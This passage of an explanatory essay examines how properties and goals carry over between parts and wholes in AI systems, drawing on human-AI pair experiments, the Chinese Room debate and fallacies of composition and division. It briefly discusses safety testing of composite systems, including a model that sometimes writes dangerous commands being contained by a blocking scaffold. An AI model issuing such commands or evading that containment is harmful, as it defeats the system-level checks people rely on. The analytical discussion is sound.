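A composite can be more coherent than its components. Suppose a scaffold asks the third model the same question four times, independently, and averages the answers. The bias still contributes 100, but the variance falls from 100 to 25, so the incoherence falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and the composite's errors are more consistent. Averaging works for estimates, but not for actions such as deleting a file. Models in a debate also don't answer independently, and *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* describes research in which pressure to agree suppressed correct minority views.

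### A person and an AI together

The largest body of evidence on human-AI pairs is also about performance. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, pairs did better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

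Pairs tended to lose on decision-making tasks and did better on creating things such as text, although few of the experiments tested this. Combining people with AI usually helped when the people were better than the AI alone, and usually hurt performance when the AI was better.

In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another, people detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached only 69%. If the partners' mistakes were independent and the person always knew whose answer to trust, the pairs could have reached 95% on the birds and 88% on the reviews. People who were good at the task were probably also good at judging when the AI was wrong.

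For the reviews, a pair would have done better if the person had accepted every answer the AI gave. If half the reviews were fake, random guessing would score 50%, and the capability-adjusted score of the pair, compared with the AI alone, would be (69 − 50)/(73 − 50), or 0.83. As with the Minecraft team, the shortfall doesn't mean that the pair was less directed toward finding the right answer than the AI was. The person may have overruled the AI because they cared a great deal about getting the answer right.

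These experiments are mainly of historical interest, because they predate assistants that carry out long tasks by themselves. AI now outperforms people at more tasks, so if the pattern still holds, a person who reviews each of the AI's decisions would lower the pair's performance more often. That wouldn't be enough reason to remove the person, because the experimenters set the goal in advance for both partners, whereas someone booking a flight or sorting photographs is also there to decide what counts as a good result.

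## Errors in reasoning from parts to wholes and back

The *fallacy of composition* is assuming, without good reason, that a whole has a property because its parts have it. For example, it would be a fallacy to infer from an AI's accuracy that a person working with it must be at least as accurate. When people worked with an AI to spot fake hotel reviews, they did worse than the AI alone. The *fallacy of division* is the reverse error of assuming, without good reason, that a part has a property because the whole has it.

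### Mass, price and stability

Some inferences from parts to wholes are sound. If a chair consists of a 5 kg frame and a 1 kg cushion, it has a mass of 6 kg, however the parts are put together. But a chair with cheap parts isn't necessarily cheap. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst's *The fallacies of composition and division* gives the example of a designer chair by Rietveld, which is expensive although its materials cost little.

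They propose two conditions for a property to carry over between parts and wholes. It must be *absolute*, meaning that we can check for it without comparing the thing with others of its kind, and *structure-independent*, meaning that it doesn't depend on how the parts are arranged.

| | Arrangement doesn't matter | Arrangement matters |
|---|---|---|
| **Absolute** | Wooden, iron: carries over | Triangular, poisonous: doesn't |
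| **Relative** | Heavy, small: doesn't | Expensive, strong: doesn't |

"Heavy" is relative, because a heavy bag and a heavy aeroplane meet different standards. A farm machine can therefore be heavy even if all its parts are light. "Poisonous" depends on structure, since sodium and chlorine are both poisonous but combine to form table salt.

Stability also depends on structure. Suppose someone stacks four bricks so that each sticks out a third of its length beyond the one below. Any two neighbouring bricks would be stable on their own. But the centre of gravity of the top three is two-thirds of a brick's length from the middle of the bottom one, which is past its edge, so the stack falls.

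The two conditions are a good guide but not a guarantee. A white chair may have grey screws, and a picture printed in tiny cyan and yellow dots looks green.

Whether a system is goal-directed depends on how its parts are connected. The ten redundant reviewers were goal-directed only as a group, while the heater and air conditioner were each goal-directed but did not form a goal-directed system when combined. Any argument that infers a whole's goal from its parts, or a part's goal from the whole, therefore needs a premise about those connections, and people often leave it out.

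### "It only predicts tokens"

One common argument about AI systems goes from part to whole:

1. A language model only predicts the next token.
2. Something that only predicts tokens has no goals.
3. This system runs on a language model.
4. Therefore, this system has no goals.

The missing premise is that nothing else in the system supplies a goal or uses the predictions to pursue one. This is true if the model's text appears on a screen that nobody reads, but false for the photo sorter, because the user's request supplies a goal and the loop carries out the model's commands.

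The second premise is also doubtful. AlphaGo's first policy network learned only to predict experts' moves, yet "it wants to win at Go" describes its play well. "Predicts" describes what the developers trained a network to do, but the best description of the resulting network may be different.

The philosopher Gottfried Leibniz (1646–1716) made a similar argument about perception, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. He imagined enlarging a thinking machine until a visitor could walk around inside it, as in a mill. The visitor would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing that explained a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to simple substances and not to machines. But a visitor to an enlarged chess program would also find only parts that move and compare numbers, and would be wrong to conclude that the program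 doesn't play to win. Perception may be different, but failing to find it in any one part isn't enough to show that.

### The Chinese Room

The best-known dispute about composition in AI concerns understanding. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) imagined being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese, but the rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to the symbols people hand in. The symbols coming in are questions, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, since he runs one by following the rules and still understands no Chinese.

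The *systems reply* is that Searle is only one part of a larger system, which also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols. The whole system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. The philosopher Georges Rey compared Searle's role to that of a computer's central processor, which nobody expects to understand what the computer is doing. On this view, Searle committed the fallacy of composition.

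Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. Everything in the system would then be in the man. He still wouldn't understand Chinese, so according to Searle the system couldn't either, because it is just a part of him.

This makes the man the whole and the system the part, so the inference now runs from whole to part. It needs the further premise that a person understands whatever any process inside him understands. We can question a similar premise about goals. In 1948, Alan Turing described a chess program that a person could carry out on paper without knowing that the symbols were chess moves. If someone memorised a good program like this, his replies would win games although he had no intention of playing chess. We could predict his replies very well by assuming that he was trying to win, even though winning wouldn't be his goal.

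Dennett and Searle argued about the systems reply in The New York Review of Books in 1982. Searle had mocked the idea that a man plus "bits of paper" could understand Chinese. Dennett answered that this phrase makes the system sound hardly bigger than the man, and suggested imagining a man plus the Library of Congress and its staff. He added that a person enjoys a pizza although no part of her does. He wrote that it is a mistake to look for the part that enjoys it, and also a mistake to conclude that a system doesn't understand Chinese because none of its parts do.

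Searle replied that he had never argued that way. His objection was that neither the man nor the system has any way to attach meaning to the symbols. He also accepted that wholes can have properties their parts lack. For example, water molecules together produce a liquid, although no single molecule is liquid.

If we take Searle at his word, his argument isn't a fallacy of composition. It relies on the explicit premise that no arrangement of formal symbols produces meaning, and the dispute is over whether that is true. His 1980 reply is harder to defend, because there he does argue that the system can't understand since it is part of the man. But he was right that the systems reply doesn't prove much either. The main evidence that the system understands is that it gives good answers, and people disagree about whether good answers are enough.

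A person can accept the systems reply for some properties but not others. Ned Block, one of the first to argue for it, also imagined the people of China phoning one another in the same pattern as the neurons of a brain in pain. He used the example to ask whether a population could plausibly be in pain when no one in it was.

The Chinese Room is weaker as an argument about goals than about understanding, at least if goals are whatever predicts behaviour. Searle granted that a robot run by a suitable arrangement of beer cans could behave exactly like a person, and denied only that it would have mental states. Dennett's letter gives the more practical example of a program that, connected to the right equipment, can really control an oil refinery. Someone who thinks that goals are inner states with meaning could still use Searle's argument, but would have to defend his premise about symbols.

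### "The system pursued it, so the model wants it"

Another argument goes from the whole to its most impressive part:

1. The system pursued a certain goal.
2. The model chose the system's actions.
3. Therefore, the model wants that goal.

The missing premise here is that the model keeps its goal when the rest of the system changes. An experimenter can check this with a replacement test, changing the user, the instructions and the scaffold. If the model keeps finding ways to reach the old goal, the premise holds. The cheese planner would fail this test because its goal changed with every instruction.

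In an example from Van Eemeren and Grootendorst, a cabinet may be irresolute although all its ministers are resolute, because they want different things and can't agree. Likewise, when a team of models keeps changing its plan, each model may still be sticking to its own.

Even when the premise holds, the test shows only that the goal comes from the model, not that the model wants things the way people do.

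### Brains and the people they belong to

Neuroscientists often describe brains in terms normally used for people. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* cites J. Z. Young, who wrote that brains contain knowledge just as books and computers do. Bennett and Hacker call this way of describing brains the *mereological fallacy* (mereology is the study of parts and wholes). They trace the point to Aristotle, who said that calling the soul angry is like saying that the soul weaves or builds.

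Bennett and Hacker (2006), in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, accept that parts can share properties with wholes, even psychological ones, since a leg can hurt and a head can itch. But they think believing and wanting are like flying, which an aeroplane does and its engines don't. We say that a small child believes the cat is under the sofa because she toddles over and looks for it. A brain can't search for the cat or look puzzled when it isn't there, so nothing a brain does could count as showing a belief.

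Dennett replied in *Philosophy as Naive Anthropology* (2007), which Better Movement's blog post *Does The Brain Think?* quotes at length. He agreed that ascribing full belief or desire to a part of the brain would be a fallacy, but wrote that scientists ascribe a weaker kind, without the usual implications about comprehension and responsibility. Just as a young child sort of believes that her father is a doctor, he argued, part of a brain can sort of believe that there is an open door ahead. Dennett considered it an empirical discovery that brain parts do things much like guessing and deciding, and said that talking this way helps scientists form hypotheses and break a complex system into simpler ones.

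Bennett and Hacker answered that "sort of believing" explains nothing. They asked whether sort of believing something gives a part of the brain a reason to act or only a sort of reason, and joked that brains are "sort of oceans" because they have waves. The child at least says that her father is a doctor and can point to his office, neither of which a part of a brain can do.

The two sides are partly talking about different errors. The fallacy of division is a bad inference, and Dennett doesn't make it if his evidence comes from studying the parts. If a researcher finds that a brain region responds to doors and its activity predicts which way the person will turn, she hasn't simply assumed that the region shares the person's beliefs. Bennett and Hacker would still reject her description of the region as believing something, however good her evidence was, because they think it makes no sense.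 *The Nonsense View*, a book chapter on their criticism, argues that the criticism fails by their own standards. Their complaint about explanation is more useful, because someone who says that a brain region "believes" something ought to be able to say what that predicts.

Bennett and Hacker's argument also applies less neatly to language models than to brains. A model can answer questions, and an engineer can move it from one composite to another and observe how it behaves. Bennett and Hacker think that ascribing psychological properties to computers is a mistake, but not a mereological one, because a computer isn't part of an animal. When a user and a model work together, the user is the one who uncontroversially wants something, and she is only a part of the composite.

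### "Every component is safe"

Safety testing invites a third argument:

1. Each component passed its safety tests.
2. The system consists only of these components.
3. Therefore, the system is safe.

Palomar College's *Distributive Fallacy* has a similar example, in which someone concludes that a machine must work perfectly because every piece was new and passed inspection at the factory.

One gap in the argument about safety is that it assumes each component will behave in the system as it did in its tests. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up in 1996 after guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4 produced a number too large for the space reserved for it. A language model that is safe with the messages its testers wrote may likewise be unsafe with the messages another model sends.

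Inferring that a system will act acceptably because each component does also requires the premise that acceptable actions can't add up to an unacceptable result. Suppose a clinic uses one model to prescribe for headaches and another to prescribe for back pain. Each prescribes at most 3 g of paracetamol a day per patient, below the usual adult limit of 4 g. A patient with both complaints could get 6 g, although both models behaved exactly as they did in their tests.

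The clinic can fix the argument by limiting each model to 2 g. The two together then can't exceed 4 g, because doses add up as masses do. So testing components separately can show that a system is safe if the limits on the components are strict enough to cover every combination.

Alignment is harder to treat this way because a component is always aligned with someone in particular. A buyer's assistant and a seller's assistant can each serve their own side faithfully and still fail to agree on a sale that both sides want. The inference from aligned components to an aligned system holds only if the components serve compatible goals and can coordinate.

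The opposite inference, from an unsafe component to an unsafe system, isn't reliable either. A model that sometimes writes dangerous commands can be part of a safe system if the scaffold blocks those commands every time.

### "The goal belongs to someone else"

The last argument denies a goal to one component because another has it:

1. A company or user has a goal.
2. The AI only serves that goal.
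3. Therefore, the AI has no goal.

Searle (1980) thinks that we say a thermostat "perceives" changes in temperature because we extend our own purposes to our tools, and that the description is therefore only a metaphor. Bennett and Hacker compare computers with slide rules, which we use to get the result of a calculation even though they don't calculate themselves.

The missing premise is that a goal can't belong to both the person who sets it and the thing that carries it out. This is false of people. An employee who takes on her manager's goal of finishing a bridge by June has that goal too, even if she would never have thought of it herself.

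The argument's conclusion is more plausible when the AI does nothing to keep the work directed at the goal. A slide rule whose markings have worn off gives bad results until someone notices, and only the user does anything about it. But the photo sorter got around an obstacle without its user's help, so during the job, the goal of sorted photographs predicted its commands as well as her wishes.

This doesn't mean that the goal is the sorter's alone, or that the sorter would keep it after the user cancelled the job. Searle can still say that the sorter doesn't literally want anything, but he needs the Chinese Room or some other argument to show that, because the fact that the user has the goal isn't enough.

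### Refusing every inference between levels

We can still learn about a composite from facts about its components. An invalid argument can have a true conclusion, and some inferences between levels are sound. For example, every message that leaves a composite leaves through some component, so if no component can send data to the internet, the composite can't either.

A full description of the parts and their connections does fix how the whole behaves. In a causal graph, the probability of any complete course of events is the product of the probabilities of each variable given its direct causes. For the mouse that is right 80% of the time, the probability that the cheese is on the left, the mouse goes left and it gets the cheese is

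0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.4.

The same goes for the right, so the mouse gets the cheese 80% of the time. Working this out requires no separate fact about the mouse and its surroundings as a whole. A MEG score depends only on the behaviour, the graph and the target, so two composites with the same components, connected in the same way and placed in the same surroundings, must get the same score for any target. This holds even for a goal that appears only at the level of the whole.

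Searle would object that behaviour doesn't settle whether a system has a mind, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, as when a steam locomotive and an electric one pull the same train at the same speed. But he too thinks mental states are caused by the brain's parts and exist in them, as liquidity does in water. He and Dennett disagree about which facts about the parts matter, but neither thinks the whole could differ while all those facts stayed the same.

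A full description of the components is hard to produce because it must cover what each one does with every possible input, including inputs no tester thought of, and what its memory contains at the start. The number of cases also grows quickly when components are connected. A program that stores twenty yes-or-no facts has about a million possible memory states, and two such programs together have over a trillion. An analyst who can't work through them all may learn more by running the composite and watching what it does.
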